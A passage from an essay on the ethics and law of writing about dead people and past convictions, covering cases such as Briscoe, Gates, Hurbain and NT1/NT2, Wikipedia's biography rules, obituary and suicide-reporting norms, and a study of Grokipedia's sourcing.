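Kant rejected the maxim that we should say only good of the dead, and held that a well-founded accusation against a dead person is still in order. The ante-mortem view needs an addition to allow such accusations, because D. may have wanted people to remember him as a good father whether he was one or not. Ott objects that on Pitcher's definition of harm, a teacher couldn't grade students fairly without harming some of them. A defender can accept that and add that a fair grade doesn't wrong the student. Wishes alone are a poor guide in any case. Herostratos burned down a temple at Ephesus so that people would remember him, and even the most damning history fulfills that wish.

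### Whether the wrong fades with time

Most people think that duties to the dead weaken over time. The Prindle Institute notes that we take seriously the wishes of a friend who has just died, but museums display Egyptian mummies even though the Egyptians probably never consented. Scarre thinks it is a mistake to let these duties fade. In *Speaking of the Dead*, he argues that a scandalous lie about Diana, Princess of Wales, is no worse than one about Cleopatra, leaving aside the distress to people alive today, because both women have their claims as the living people they once were, however long ago they died.

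He concedes that people may care less about the distant future, as many do. The destruction of Troy a century after Priam's death would probably have been less bad for him, because he would have cared less about it. Scarre also says that if someone cares only about the opinion of their family and friends, a slander harms them only if it reaches those people, which it can't once they have all died. If D. was like that, a lie will no longer be able to harm him after a lifetime or so, much as people commonly believe. A poet who hoped for readers in two thousand years could be harmed for much longer.

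Scarre could still say that the lie wrongs D. after it can no longer harm him. In *Speaking of the Dead* he suggests, following Kant, that a slander wrongs even a person who didn't care about their reputation, because it fails to respect them as a moral agent. But in *The vulnerability of the dead* he writes that a slander may neither harm nor wrong someone who had made that indifference clear. His claim that the wrong never fades requires the Kantian position, because wrongs that depend on what people cared about fade when the caring ends.

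Ott uses the passing of time as an argument against the whole theory. He imagines a Mrs White, who devoted her life to her laundromat, and asks when the rest of us may stop worrying about what she wanted. He adds that if the interests of all the dead count, there are far too many for anyone to respect. This objection is strong against a duty to keep dead people's businesses going but much weaker against a duty not to lie about them, because a writer can avoid lying about billions of people at once. Williams finds a similar gap in Herzog's book, which doesn't explain why a dead person's interest in their reputation should weaken or how quickly.

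### Which rules depend on the answer

A damaging claim about a dead person needs evidence, however long ago they died, because readers deserve the truth even if the dead can't be wronged. Fair criticism of the dead is acceptable on every view in this debate, although a writer who knows that a family is in mourning has reason to leave out cruel details that add nothing.

Permission is a harder question because it depends on whether D. himself has a claim. If he does, his daughter can't give it away by agreeing to publish his secret, and a stranger could reasonably object on his behalf. If the only duties are to survivors, her agreement is enough, and after her death nobody's agreement is needed. The answer also affects how much time to spend correcting a small error about a dead person with no surviving family rather than one about a living person.

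While the question remains open, a developer could treat a dead person's known wish for privacy as a reason to leave something out, unless a good enough purpose outweighs it. D.'s illiteracy would then stay out of a five-sentence biography. It could go into a history of how working people hid that they couldn't read, where it would help explain something about many other lives.

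## When a past conviction belongs in the account

A court fined D. for theft at a public hearing, so he could not hide the fine as a man can hide that he never learned to read. Courts sit in public so that people can see how judges use their power, and employers, neighbours and historians can all use an accurate record of convictions. But D. also had an interest in having people forget the theft. If it had come up every time he looked for work, he would have gone on being punished for decades after he paid the fine, and he would have had less reason to stay honest.

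Old records used to be hard to find, which helped people like D. To learn about a fine from 1989, someone had to visit a court office or look through old local newspapers. A model with search can put the same fine in the second sentence of a biography for anyone who types his name. Courts and newsrooms have already dealt with versions of this problem in films, magazines and search engines.

### Spent convictions in Britain

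Under the *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974*, many British convictions become spent after a set time, meaning the law no longer holds them against the person. HoldtheFrontPage's *Law column*, written for journalists, explains that the aim is to give former prisoners a second chance at jobs and relationships. People with spent convictions don't have to declare them to most employers, although there are extensive exceptions for particular kinds of work.

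The waiting time depends on the sentence and on the person's age at conviction. Unlock, a charity for people with criminal records, notes that some of the periods changed in October 2023, and Jaffa Law's *Important changes to rehabilitation periods for offenders* (2024) adds that the changes apply to old sentences too. An adult's fine took five years to become spent under the original Act and now takes one. If D. lived in England, his theft was spent by 1994. A web page that correctly described a conviction as unspent in 2015 may be wrong today, and a model that learned from the page may repeat the outdated claim.

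The Act restricts publishers less than many people assume. As Inforrm (2017) explains, it punishes some unauthorised disclosures, mainly by officials, but creates no general liability for revealing a spent conviction. The person convicted can sue for libel, but the publisher can win by proving that the conviction happened, unless the claimant proves that the publisher acted with malice. This is a rare exception to the rule in England that truth is a complete defence to libel.

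Malice here means a spiteful or otherwise improper motive, unlike actual malice in US law. A man who posts his neighbour's old shoplifting conviction to win an argument about a fence might lose in court, but a reporter who mentions it for a good reason would not. The exception was still in force in August 2026, but it puts little pressure on AI developers because nobody at a developer holds a grudge against D. The person with the improper motive is more likely to be a user who asks a model for a neighbour's record and posts the answer.

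### The American change of mind

California once gave people more protection against exposure of their past than this. In *Briscoe v. Reader's Digest Association, Inc* (1971), the California Supreme Court traced that protection to *Melvin v. Reid*, a case from forty years earlier. A former prostitute had been acquitted in a very public murder trial, then married and made friends who knew nothing about it. Seven years after the trial, a film told her story accurately and used her real maiden name. An appeal court held that the film-makers could use the facts, which were on the public record, but not her name.

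Marvin Briscoe and another man hijacked a truck in Kentucky in 1956, fought a gun battle with the police, and discovered that they had stolen four machines for setting up bowling pins. Eleven years later, Reader's Digest used the story in an article about current truck thefts, naming Briscoe but not saying when the crime happened. Briscoe said that his 11-year-old daughter and his friends learned of the crime from the magazine and abandoned him.

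The court let him sue. It reasoned that the facts of an old crime can still teach readers something, but that the offender's name usually only satisfies their curiosity. While a case is open, publishing the name may bring witnesses forward or warn other people, but those reasons no longer apply once the case is over and the offender is free. The judges made an exception for people whose names are fixed in public memory, such as a political assassin.

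In *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), the same court gave up this rule for facts that a publisher takes from public court records. The plaintiff had pleaded guilty in 1992 to being an accessory after the fact to a contract killing. He served his sentence, lived quietly and obtained a certificate of rehabilitation. In 2001 a television documentary named him and showed his photograph. The court found that a series of US Supreme Court decisions barred his claim. In the first, from 1975, a father had sued a broadcaster for naming his 17-year-old daughter, who had died during a rape. He lost because the reporter had found her name in public court papers. In 1979 the justices held that even the rehabilitation of a 14-year-old suspect was not a strong enough reason to punish newspapers for naming him.

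The justices worried that reporters would censor themselves if they had to guess which true facts a jury might find offensive. The plaintiff's lawyer, quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004), saw "something fundamentally unfair about exposing and re-exposing" a man who had already been punished. Both views are reasonable, but the law now follows the justices. An American developer whose model accurately repeats a conviction from a court file faces little legal risk, however old the conviction is. The law is slightly less clear when a model recalls a conviction from training and nobody can trace it to a court file. The Supreme Court's broader protection covers true, lawfully obtained information "about a matter of public significance", and a petty theft from 1989 may not qualify.

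### Germany and the right to be forgotten

Germany's leading case concerned the murder of several soldiers at an arms depot in Lebach in 1969. A broadcaster made a television drama that named and pictured a man who had helped the killers, and planned to show it shortly before his release from prison. The Federal Constitutional Court stopped the broadcast in 1973. It held that the public's interest in a serious crime comes first while the crime is news, but that the offender's return to society can matter more later, and that society also gains if that return succeeds.

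The same court considered online archives in 2019, in a case known as Right to be Forgotten I, which the European Court of Human Rights summarises in *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). A German court had convicted a man of murder in 1982, and the magazine Der Spiegel had published his full name in its coverage. In 2009, seven years after his release, he discovered that the articles were online and among the first results for his name. The judges held that people can make a fresh start only if they can leave their past behind, even when it includes a murder. But they said no one has a right to remove whatever doesn't suit their image of themselves. They criticised the lower court for not considering a compromise, such as leaving the articles intact but making them harder to find by searching for the man's name.

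Search engines across the European Union had been making that kind of compromise since 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice decided the Google Spain case. A search engine must sometimes delist a page on request, which means removing it from the results for a person's name, even though the page is lawful. The page stays online and can still appear when someone searches for the event. Guidelines written after the ruling favour delisting for minor offences committed long ago and don't require the person to prove harm.

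In 2019 the Court of Justice added that even when a search engine keeps a link to a page about an early stage of a criminal case, it must arrange its results so that the overall picture matches the current legal position. A page that reports an acquittal should therefore come before one that reports the arrest. A model can meet this standard more easily than a list of links can, because it can report the arrest and the acquittal in the same sentence.

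In two English claims from 2018, businessmen with spent convictions for conspiracy asked for reports of their crimes to be delisted from Google. *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), the Judiciary of England and Wales' summary of the judgment, leaves out their names, because naming them would have defeated the purpose of a successful claim. Briscoe's name, by contrast, has been in the title of a famous case for over fifty years. NT1 had gone to trial for false accounting and received four years in prison. The judge refused his request because he was still in business, had never accepted his guilt and had misled both the public and the court. NT2 had pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to carry out surveillance and received six months. The judge ruled in his favour because he was sorry, he had moved to a different kind of business, and nobody needed a warning about him.

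A model can often establish whether an old crime bears on what the person does now. A conviction for false accounting matters to somebody who is about to invest with NT1, but would matter much less if NT1 had become a gardener. A model can't watch a claimant give evidence, as a judge can, to decide whether the remorse is real, and it shouldn't guess from newspaper quotations.

### Changing the archive itself

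*Hurbain* went further than delisting, because it concerned the text of the newspaper article itself. In 1994 the Belgian daily Le Soir named a doctor, whom the judgment calls G., as the drunk driver in a crash that killed two people and injured three. A court gave him a suspended sentence in 2000, and he obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the paper put its archive online for free. The article became the first Google result for G.'s name, and he feared losing his patients. Belgian courts ordered Le Soir to replace his name with X in the online version. The publisher complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the order violated freedom of expression, and lost by 12 votes to 5, Inforrm reports.

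The judges set out seven matters to weigh when someone asks a newspaper to alter its archive:

- the nature of the information
- the time since the events and since publication
- its interest today, including to historians
- how well known the person is, and their conduct since
- the harm that continued publication does
- how easy the article is to find
- the effect on press freedom

Most of them favoured G. Only one article had ever covered his part in the crash, he had never sought publicity, and the judges did not think the offence was too serious for time to reduce its importance. They contrasted him with two men who had murdered a well-known German actor. In 2018 the Strasbourg court had let the German courts refuse those men anonymity, partly because the men had gone to the press themselves. The judges also warned that rehabilitation alone does not create a right to be forgotten.

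Media Defence, an organisation that supports journalists, calls the decision an unnecessary extension of that right. The decision was also unusual. A survey conducted for the case covered 33 countries and found twelve where courts or authorities had handled requests to alter news sites. Only two orders had removed or anonymised information about a prosecution or conviction, and in those cases the person had been acquitted or the information was false.

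A generated biography is more like the results of a search for someone's name than a newspaper archive. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between a publisher, which preserves what it once reported, and a search engine, which helps people gather everything about a person into a profile. A model writes the profile itself. If it leaves out D.'s fine, the newspaper's report stays in the archive. A developer therefore needs less justification to leave an old conviction out of an account than a court needs to change an archive.

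### What newsrooms do

Journalists had been setting their own limits. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code in the US, reporters should consider the long-term effects of stories that stay online. Under Britain's Editors' Code, newspapers should not generally identify relatives of someone convicted or accused of a crime without the relatives' consent, unless they are genuinely relevant to the story. By that standard, a writer has no reason to mention D.'s theft in an account of his daughter.

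In June 2021 the Associated Press (AP), the international news agency, stopped naming suspects in brief reports of minor crimes. People had begged it for years to remove old stories about them, and Nieman Lab (2021) quotes an AP executive who found some of the requests "heart-rending". John Daniszewski, in *Why we’re no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories*, explains that AP often picks up such reports because they are odd or funny and then never covers the case again, so it may not know whether prosecutors later dropped the charge. AP also stopped publishing photographs of these suspects and linking to other stories that name them. It still names suspects in serious crimes such as murder, which it expects to keep following, and the new rule does not cover searches for fugitives.

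Poynter (2021) notes that a short item on an arrest may be the only thing a news organisation ever publishes about a case, which is hardest on people who are never convicted. A model trained on such items will have data on many arrests and few dropped charges. Like AP, it seldom has information about how a minor case ended, so the same reason applies for leaving out the person's name or, in a biography, the arrest.

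Some newspapers also review stories they have already published. The Boston Globe's "Fresh Start" scheme lets people ask the newspaper to reconsider old stories about them. Such schemes help only people who know about the story and are willing to ask. Their effect on AI models is uncertain, because a developer may have copied the old version before the newspaper changed it.

### When the subject is dead

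Most of these arguments concern the rest of an offender's life. G. wanted to keep his patients and Briscoe his friends. D. no longer needs a job or a second chance, so the strongest reason for forgetting his theft has gone. Historians may also become more interested in a crime as the people involved die.

But his daughter is still alive. She stole nothing, and she could learn about his fine from a chatbot in the week of his funeral, much as Briscoe's daughter learned about her father's past from a magazine when she was 11. In *M.L. v. Slovakia*, the case brought by the dead priest's mother, the Strasbourg court objected mainly to lurid and poorly supported claims, so it probably would not have objected to a sober sentence about a real fine. American law, under which a father lost in the US Supreme Court in 1975, would help D.'s daughter even less.

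Fairness to D. also matters. Unlike NT2, who could go to court and show that he had changed, D. can't explain that he stole when he was out of work or that he later repaid the owner, and a court list is unlikely to record either. By 1994 the law had stopped holding the theft against him, and he lived for another thirty years. A writer who calls him a "convicted thief" in his obituary holds the theft against him again when he can no longer answer. Living people with old convictions may also care how they will be described after they die, although few seem likely to return to crime over it.

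### The record of someone who was killed

On 9 August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, who was 18. On the day of his funeral, The New York Times published a profile that said he "was no angel" and mentioned drugs and alcohol, a scuffle with a neighbour, and rap lyrics that it called "by turns contemplative and vulgar". None of these was a conviction. The profile also reported that he had finished high school and was planning to learn a trade.

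Many readers objected, and iMediaEthics' *Calling Michael Brown 'No Angel' a 'Blunder,' NYTimes public editor says* describes the dispute. Margaret Sullivan, who handled readers' complaints at the paper, called the phrase a blunder. She also criticised the timing and the decision to print the profile beside one of the officer, as if the two men were in the same position. The reporter, John Eligon, said he wished he had changed the phrase. He had meant it to refer to the article's opening, where Brown told his parents he had seen an angel. The national editor, Alison Mitchell, defended the profile as nuanced and said the paper would have written about a young white man in the same way.

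HuffPost reports that many critics saw a pattern of the media maligning black victims of crime. Mitchell's assurance could not settle whether they were right, because it was about what the paper would have done in a hypothetical case. The Dish's *No Angel* (2014) quotes a different objection from the journalist Matthew Yglesias. When he was about Brown's age, a police officer caught him and two friends drinking beer in a New York park and wrote them citations. No newspaper reported it, because the officer hadn't shot them. Most people did something at 18 that would look bad in print, and reporters look for it only when somebody has died. A reader may then think an ordinary fact helps explain the death.

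A model that summarises such a profile can make it harsher. A summary could easily keep "no angel", because the phrase is short and memorable, but leave out the story about the vision, which was the only thing that softened it.

A victim's past belongs in a report of the killing if it helps explain the killing. For example, a man might be shot by someone he had once robbed, or a court might hear evidence of his earlier violence because the defendant claims self-defence. An unrelated conviction from years before explains nothing and can suggest that the victim deserved to be killed. The same test should apply to the person who killed them, whose old drug conviction may be just as irrelevant.

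### People never tried, and people cleared too late

Death ends a prosecution, so some accusations never reach a verdict. In many countries it also ends the threat of a libel suit. That threat kept the accusations against Jimmy Savile out of the press while he lived, but it also makes editors check their evidence. A writer who accuses someone recently dead has to check the evidence just as carefully without it. The account should leave out a single anonymous claim against a private person. When many people make similar accusations against a famous man and an official inquiry examines them, leaving them out would mislead readers about the most important thing known about him. The account should still say that he never stood trial.

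Courts can also quash convictions years later. *Hurbain* mentions a French businessman who in 2016 found a web page about his convictions. In 2019 a court quashed the one for tax fraud. Anyone who relied on the old page after that would have reported a conviction that no longer stood.

Sometimes a conviction is corrected only after the person has died. In 1944 South Carolina executed George Stinney, a black 14-year-old, for murdering two white girls. A judge threw out the conviction in 2014 because Stinney had not had a fair trial. It is now wrong to call him a convicted murderer, but saying that the judge proved him innocent would go beyond the ruling. The British government pardoned Timothy Evans in 1966, sixteen years after his execution for the murder of his baby daughter. By then the public knew that John Christie, who had lived in the same house, was a serial killer.

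Accounts of Stinney and Evans should include their convictions, because that is why people look them up, and should give the later decision in the same sentence. If a model leaves that decision for the last paragraph, some readers will never reach it. If a court has quashed an obscure person's conviction, it is usually kinder to leave out both the conviction and the quashing, unless the user has already heard about the case.

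### A test of relevance

The court decisions and newsroom rules support a test with seven questions:

| Question | Reason to include the conviction | Reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the record? | A court document or reliable report clearly about this person | The model's memory alone, or a possible namesake |
| What was the outcome? | A conviction that still stands | An acquittal, a dropped charge, or no known outcome |
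| Does it bear on what the user asked? | It helps to answer the question | The answer is complete without it |
| How serious was it? | It killed or gravely harmed someone | It led to a small fine |
| How old is it? | It is recent, or part of a pattern | It is spent, or the offender was very young |
| Did the person have a public role? | The crime involved that role | The person was always private |
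| What would it do to people alive now? | It warns people at risk, or recognises a victim | It hurts relatives or victims and helps nobody |

Under the first two questions, a poor record or an unknown outcome is enough to keep a private person's supposed crime out of the account, however serious it sounds. The main exception is a serious accusation that is itself of public importance, as with Savile. The account must then present it as an accusation.

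Among the remaining questions, the conviction's link to what the user asked usually matters most. That link better explains why NT1 lost and NT2 won than the ages of their convictions do. But a very serious crime belongs in any general account of the person who committed it. A short life of a painter who murdered his wife has to include the murder, even if the user asked about him as a painter. If a conviction is spent, that is a strong reason to leave it out while the person is alive. After the person's death, its spent status still shows that the matter was legally closed, but no longer protects anybody's prospects.

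The daughter of a violent man may want his conviction left out, while the woman he injured may want people to know about it. When living people disagree like this, the seriousness of the crime is a better guide to whether to include the conviction than the number of people who would be upset.

### Three requests about D.

Suppose that the model has found a reliable report of D.'s fine and is sure that it concerns the joiner and not his namesake.

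The fine should stay out of a memorial text. It was minor, it dated from 35 years before his death, and people at a funeral do not expect a complete record. If his daughter wants to include it, perhaps because he used to laugh at himself when he told the story, the model should help her. It shouldn't raise the subject first, since she may not know about the fine.

The fine also has no place in a report of the road accident, because it doesn't help explain the crash. A recent conviction for drunk driving would be relevant if D. had been driving and the police said he had been drinking. If the police charge another driver, the model needs to be careful about that driver's record as well. In England, publishing a defendant's earlier convictions before a trial can prejudice the jury and may be contempt of court.

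The theft is relevant to only one of the requests, the history of local crime, and even there the historian rarely needs D.'s name. The court in *Briscoe* separated the facts of an old crime from the identity of the person who committed it, and the Belgian judges in G.'s case thought his crash had only statistical value in a debate on road safety. The model can count D.'s theft in the total for 1989, or describe it without naming him. In a small town, "a local joiner" might be enough to identify him, so the model should leave out his trade too. His name would belong in the history if the theft had been important in itself, for instance by exposing a corrupt magistrate. In a hundred years there will be little reason to withhold his name, and somebody tracing the family may be glad to find it.

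If the history also covers the namesake's fraud trial, it should give his age or another detail that distinguishes him from D. Leaving D. out of the book won't protect him if readers mistake the fraudster for the joiner they knew.

### Does leaving it out falsify history?

The five dissenting judges in *Hurbain* thought the court should have protected a "right to remember". Judge Ranzoni wrote for them that nobody can tell in advance which old facts will matter. Someone unknown today may run for office in ten years, and a report that looks trivial may help explain later events. Historians in the United States had a similar worry about the Californian lawsuit, which History News Network's *Steven Gates' Case Could Affect Work Of Historians* covered before it was decided. If a model left out every minor conviction, its biographies of a town's residents would understate how common theft was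 there.

Judge Krenc, who voted with the majority, replied that the fear of rewriting history was unfounded, since the court's criteria already give weight to historical interest. For short biographies, a simpler reply is that five sentences about D. leave out almost everything he did, and nobody calls that a falsification. An omission misleads when it gives readers a wrong idea about what they wanted to know. Leaving out the fine doesn't mislead someone who asks what sort of work D. did, but it would have misled a shopkeeper who asked in 1990 whether to trust him with the till.

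That reply becomes weaker as more people get their information only from chatbots. A fact that every model leaves out is nearly lost, even if a newspaper still has it. Spain's Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in 2018, when two people objected to a 1985 article in El País about their arrest for drug trafficking. The court barred the paper's search engine from returning the article in searches for their names, but refused to remove the names from the text. A researcher could still find it by subject or date. A model can similarly leave D.'s fine out of a general biography and mention it when someone asks about thefts in the town in 1989.

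A model that leaves out a conviction must still never deny it. If a user asks directly whether D. had a criminal record and the model has a reliable report of a conviction, answering "no" would be a lie. The model can say that it found a 1989 court fine for theft and nothing else.

The same question about a living private person is harder. In Britain, someone with a spent conviction may lawfully answer "no" when most employers ask about a criminal record, and a chatbot that discloses the conviction undoes that protection. A developer could have the model decline to answer, but it would have to decline for every private person, because declining only when it had found a conviction would reveal that there was one. That would also prevent it from telling users when it had found no reliable report of a crime, which someone facing a false rumour needs them to know.

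## How biographers, obituary writers and encyclopedia editors write a life

Deciding whether to include D.'s fine settles at most one sentence of his biography. The writer still has to choose the other facts, decide how much space to give each, and word them fairly. Encyclopedia editors, journalists and biographers have developed rules for these choices, some after bad mistakes.

### Wikipedia's rules for the living

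In May 2005 an unregistered user created a Wikipedia article falsely stating that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Seigenthaler had been Robert Kennedy's friend and aide. The text stayed online until September, and Seigenthaler called it "Internet character assassination" in USA Today. The man who wrote the article later admitted he had done it as a joke. That December, Wikipedia stopped unregistered users from creating articles, and its volunteers began drafting a separate policy for living people.

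Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, as worded in May 2024, requires editors to delete any contentious claim that lacks a good source immediately, before any discussion. The rule covers praise as well as accusations, and anyone who wants to restore a claim must justify it. In 2006 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, asked editors to remove suspicious and possibly libellous statements rather than mark them "citation needed", which leaves them visible to readers.

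Editors may not rely on trial transcripts or other court records for claims about a living person, although they may sometimes use a record to add detail to what a reliable publication has already reported. This is stricter than the relevance test for convictions, which accepts a court document that is clearly about the right person. The stricter rule suits volunteers, who can easily find a court list that refers to a different man with the same name. A model looking for D. could make the same mistake, so it should look for a press report as well.

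Wikipedia's rules on weight forbid giving disproportionate space to one viewpoint or to recent events, and they apply to section headings as well as sentences. The policy requires biographies to be fair at all times, even though some editors accept temporary imbalance in other articles because somebody will eventually improve them. An unbalanced answer from a chatbot is even harder to justify, because the user may never see a better one.

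Encyclopedia editors generally decide how much space to give each point by how much reliable sources have published on it. This works well for a senator but badly for a surgeon whose only press coverage was of a lawsuit she won. Under the policy, editors writing about little-known people should therefore include only what is relevant to why the person is known, and cut the text back when in doubt.

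The policy gives the example of John and Jane Doe's "messy divorce". If the divorce matters and has good sources, the article should say that they divorced and leave out "messy". If several major newspapers report that a politician had an affair and the politician denies it, the article should report the allegation and the denial without stating that the affair happened.

Wikipedia's rules generally advise against a biography of someone if reliable sources cover them only in connection with a single event, they are otherwise likely to remain obscure, and either the event or their part in it was minor or poorly documented. Editors usually cover such a person in the article about the event. John Hinckley Jr., who tried to assassinate President Reagan, has his own article because his role was large and well documented. If a user asks about a witness to a minor accident, a model can follow the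 same rule by describing what the witness did without searching for details of their childhood or career.

When a private person is accused of a crime, Wikipedia editors must "seriously consider" leaving the accusation out of every article until a court convicts. This is weaker than a ban, and it doesn't cover public figures. If two courts reach results that seem to conflict, the article has to explain both. O. J. Simpson, for example, was acquitted of murder and later found liable in a civil trial.

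Most of these protections end at death, but they can continue for six months, a year or at most two years. The extension mainly covers contentious material that affects living relatives and friends, such as a possible suicide or a gruesome crime. Because the rule depends on these survivors, editors can apply it without deciding whether duties to the dead fade. If D. died in March 2024, the longest extension ran out in March 2026. His daughter and his namesake are still alive, so the policy still protects them in any Wikipedia article that mentions them, including one about D.

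### What belongs in an obituary

A journalist writes a newspaper obituary, whereas the family usually writes and pays for a death notice. Readers expect a death notice to be kind, but they expect an obituary to mention a politician's scandal or a singer's addiction if it shaped the life, and also to explain why the person mattered. Some obituary writers have used euphemisms for faults, such as "convivial" for a man who drank too much. A model should avoid these euphemisms because some readers will miss the meaning and others will start to suspect hidden meanings in words meant literally.

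An obituary writer confirms the death first, normally with a relative, a funeral home or an official. Wikipedia's editors presume that anyone born within the past 115 years is alive unless a reliable source has confirmed their death. This presumption makes sense because announcing a living person's death can send their family into a panic, while describing a dead person as alive for another week usually just leaves the account out of date. For D., a model needs a source that identifies the joiner by more than his name.

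Newspapers often give the cause of death, especially when the person was famous or died young. If the family declined to disclose it, they may report that instead. A writer shouldn't guess it from hints. "Died suddenly" can mean a heart attack, and a request for donations to a mental health charity may only mean that the person supported its work.

Obituaries traditionally list surviving relatives, but this doesn't make them public figures. Wikipedia editors must remove poorly sourced names of private relatives, and they generally don't name a well-known person's young children unless the children are well known themselves. A short AI-written biography can mention "a daughter" without naming her, unless she is part of the story or asked for the text.

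### Writing about suicide

Detailed or dramatic coverage of a suicide can lead vulnerable readers to imitate it. The World Health Organization and charities such as Samaritans therefore advise journalists not to describe the method, identify the exact place, or present the death as a solution to the person's problems. They also advise against naming a single cause, such as a divorce or a lost job, because suicide usually has several. They recommend telling readers where to find help. Under Britain's Editors' Code, newspapers should avoid excessive detail about the method.

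If a coroner or the family has confirmed that a public figure died by suicide, one plain sentence about it is usually enough in a biography. "Died by suicide" is better than "committed suicide", a phrase left over from when suicide was a crime. A short account of a private person can normally leave out the cause of death. A model should never suggest that someone died by suicide just because the death was sudden or the person had been depressed.

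Unlike a newspaper, an AI model in a chat answers individual people, and it may have no way to tell whether someone who asks exactly how a singer died is a fan, a student or a person thinking about suicide. It can confirm what is publicly known about the death, leave out the method, and include information about support if there is any sign of distress.

### Truth or piety

The English writer Samuel Johnson argued for candour in biography in *Rambler 60, Saturday, 13 October 1750*. He wrote that a faithful account of almost any life would be useful to somebody, because people everywhere are "deceived by the same fallacies" and moved by the same hopes. Readers can learn from someone else's mistakes only if the biographer includes them. Many people thought it an act of piety to hide a friend's faults, even after the friend had died and could no longer suffer from their discovery. Johnson complained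 that biographers therefore praised everyone in the same way, and readers couldn't tell their subjects apart. If the memory of the dead deserves regard, he wrote, there is "yet more respect to be paid to knowledge, to virtue, and to truth".

Biographers also have serious reasons to leave out some of a dead man's faults. A friend may know about a man's drinking only because the man trusted him, and the friend should still honor that trust after the man dies. The dead man can't explain himself, and his children will have to live among people who have read about his drinking. The written record also preserves quarrels and debts better than years of quiet patience, so a writer who includes every fault in it may produce a less accurate portrait than a friend who leaves some out. And because the dead man can no longer cheat or hurt anyone, readers may want to know about his faults out of little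 more than curiosity.

The argument about records is good, but it supports keeping a sense of proportion rather than staying silent. The argument about trust is stronger when a private person's secret harmed nobody. It is weak when silence would protect an abuser's reputation at the expense of the people he abused, because they never agreed to keep the secret. The purpose of the text also matters. People at a funeral know that a eulogy is selective, so the speaker can leave out the man's drinking but shouldn't claim that he never drank. Encyclopedia readers don't expect that kind of selectivity and may take silence to mean that there was nothing to tell.

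A candid biographer can still leave details out. Johnson saw no use in learning that the essayist Joseph Addison had an irregular pulse, but he praised the Roman historian Sallust for noticing that the conspirator Catiline alternated between walking quickly and slowly, which showed his agitation. Johnson also thought a short talk with a man's servant could reveal more than a formal biography built from public papers.

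A model writing about D. usually has only the public papers. Johnson worried that a biographer who waits too long will find the telling details forgotten, while one who writes at once may let friendship or fear distort the story. A model has no friendship with D. to distort its account, but it also has no one's memories of him to draw on, so it is likely to invent details if it describes him vividly.

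### Words and thoughts nobody recorded

Readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own. Wikipedia requires a citation beside every quotation. A biographer can paraphrase, shorten a quotation with an ellipsis or translate it, but can't invent one that sounds like the person. An invented quotation can damage someone's reputation even if they held the opinion in it, because the wording may make them seem vain or cruel.

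US law is more tolerant of small changes to quotations. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst complained that a journalist had quoted him as saying things he hadn't said. The Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation doesn't prove actual malice unless the change materially alters the meaning. A model has less reason to alter a quotation than a journalist with untidy notes, because it can copy the words from a page it has retrieved. If it can't find the source, it should paraphrase what it can support or leave the remark out.

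A claim about what someone thought or felt, such as "She feared the operation", also needs evidence, which could be a letter, a diary, an interview or someone she told. Without it, the writer can give the facts and mark the inference, as in "She postponed the operation twice, perhaps because she feared it." "He must have felt" is no better than an unsupported "he felt", because it presents a guess as a certainty.

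Writing in a dead person's voice combines both problems. A museum chatbot that introduces itself as a dead soldier and describes his last night is producing invented quotations, even without quotation marks. The museum could instead have a narrator describe the night and read from his letters. If D.'s daughter asks for a eulogy in her father's voice, she knows the words are new, but the mourners may not. The model can write it and suggest that she introduce it as what she imagines he would have said. The eulogy shouldn't have him forgive someone, confess to something or change his mind about his will.

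Fiction is different because readers don't expect a record of events. A novelist may invent a conversation for a dead queen, as long as the book isn't presented as history. Satire can go further. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a crude parody of an interview with a famous preacher, after a jury found that nobody could reasonably take it as fact. But labeling a work as fiction doesn't always protect it, and German courts upheld an injunction against *Mephisto* even though it was a novel.

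Satire also works less well on people nobody has heard of. Readers recognise an exaggeration about a president because they know what the president really did, but they can't tell which parts of a sketch about D. are jokes. For someone private or recently dead, a model can change the name and identifying details and write about an invented joiner. For a public figure, the label should appear inside the text, where it is more likely to survive when someone reposts a paragraph.

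### Grokipedia's lives

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, is the largest test so far of how a model writes biographies without these editors. Elon Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers too left-wing. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 of its articles, nearly the whole site at launch, with Wikipedia's. Many were close copies. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations but only 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while "generally unreliable" ones made up 2.9% of Wikipedia's and 5.4% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's own ratings favour Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for a Wikimedia company, but Grokipedia's sources also scored worse on an independent set of ratings.

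Some of Grokipedia's citations show how little was checked. A sentence near the start of its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, relied on a public chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok had ended its answer by calling some of the material speculative. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to public Grok chats. Wikipedia's editors try to avoid circular reporting, in which a publication repeats a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the publication as proof. When Grokipedia cites a Grok chat, the same family of models has written both the claim and its source, with no outside publication in between. Another Grokipedia article described a former political aide's suicide, including the method, and cited the conspiracy website InfoWars to cast doubt on the official finding.

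In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, describes finding a damaging falsehood in her own encyclopedia entry. The entry falsely claimed that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim came from a hostile writer, whom no careful biographer would have used as the only source.

Grokipedia's sourcing may have changed since then, but it still differs from Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, updated October 2026) sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type of source, using 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles on all kinds of topics. Grokipedia cited proportionally less journalism and academic work than Wikipedia, and more user-generated content and publications by think tanks and campaign groups. These categories don't measure accuracy. But when a biography of a living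 person cites social media posts instead of news reports, fewer people have usually checked the claim.

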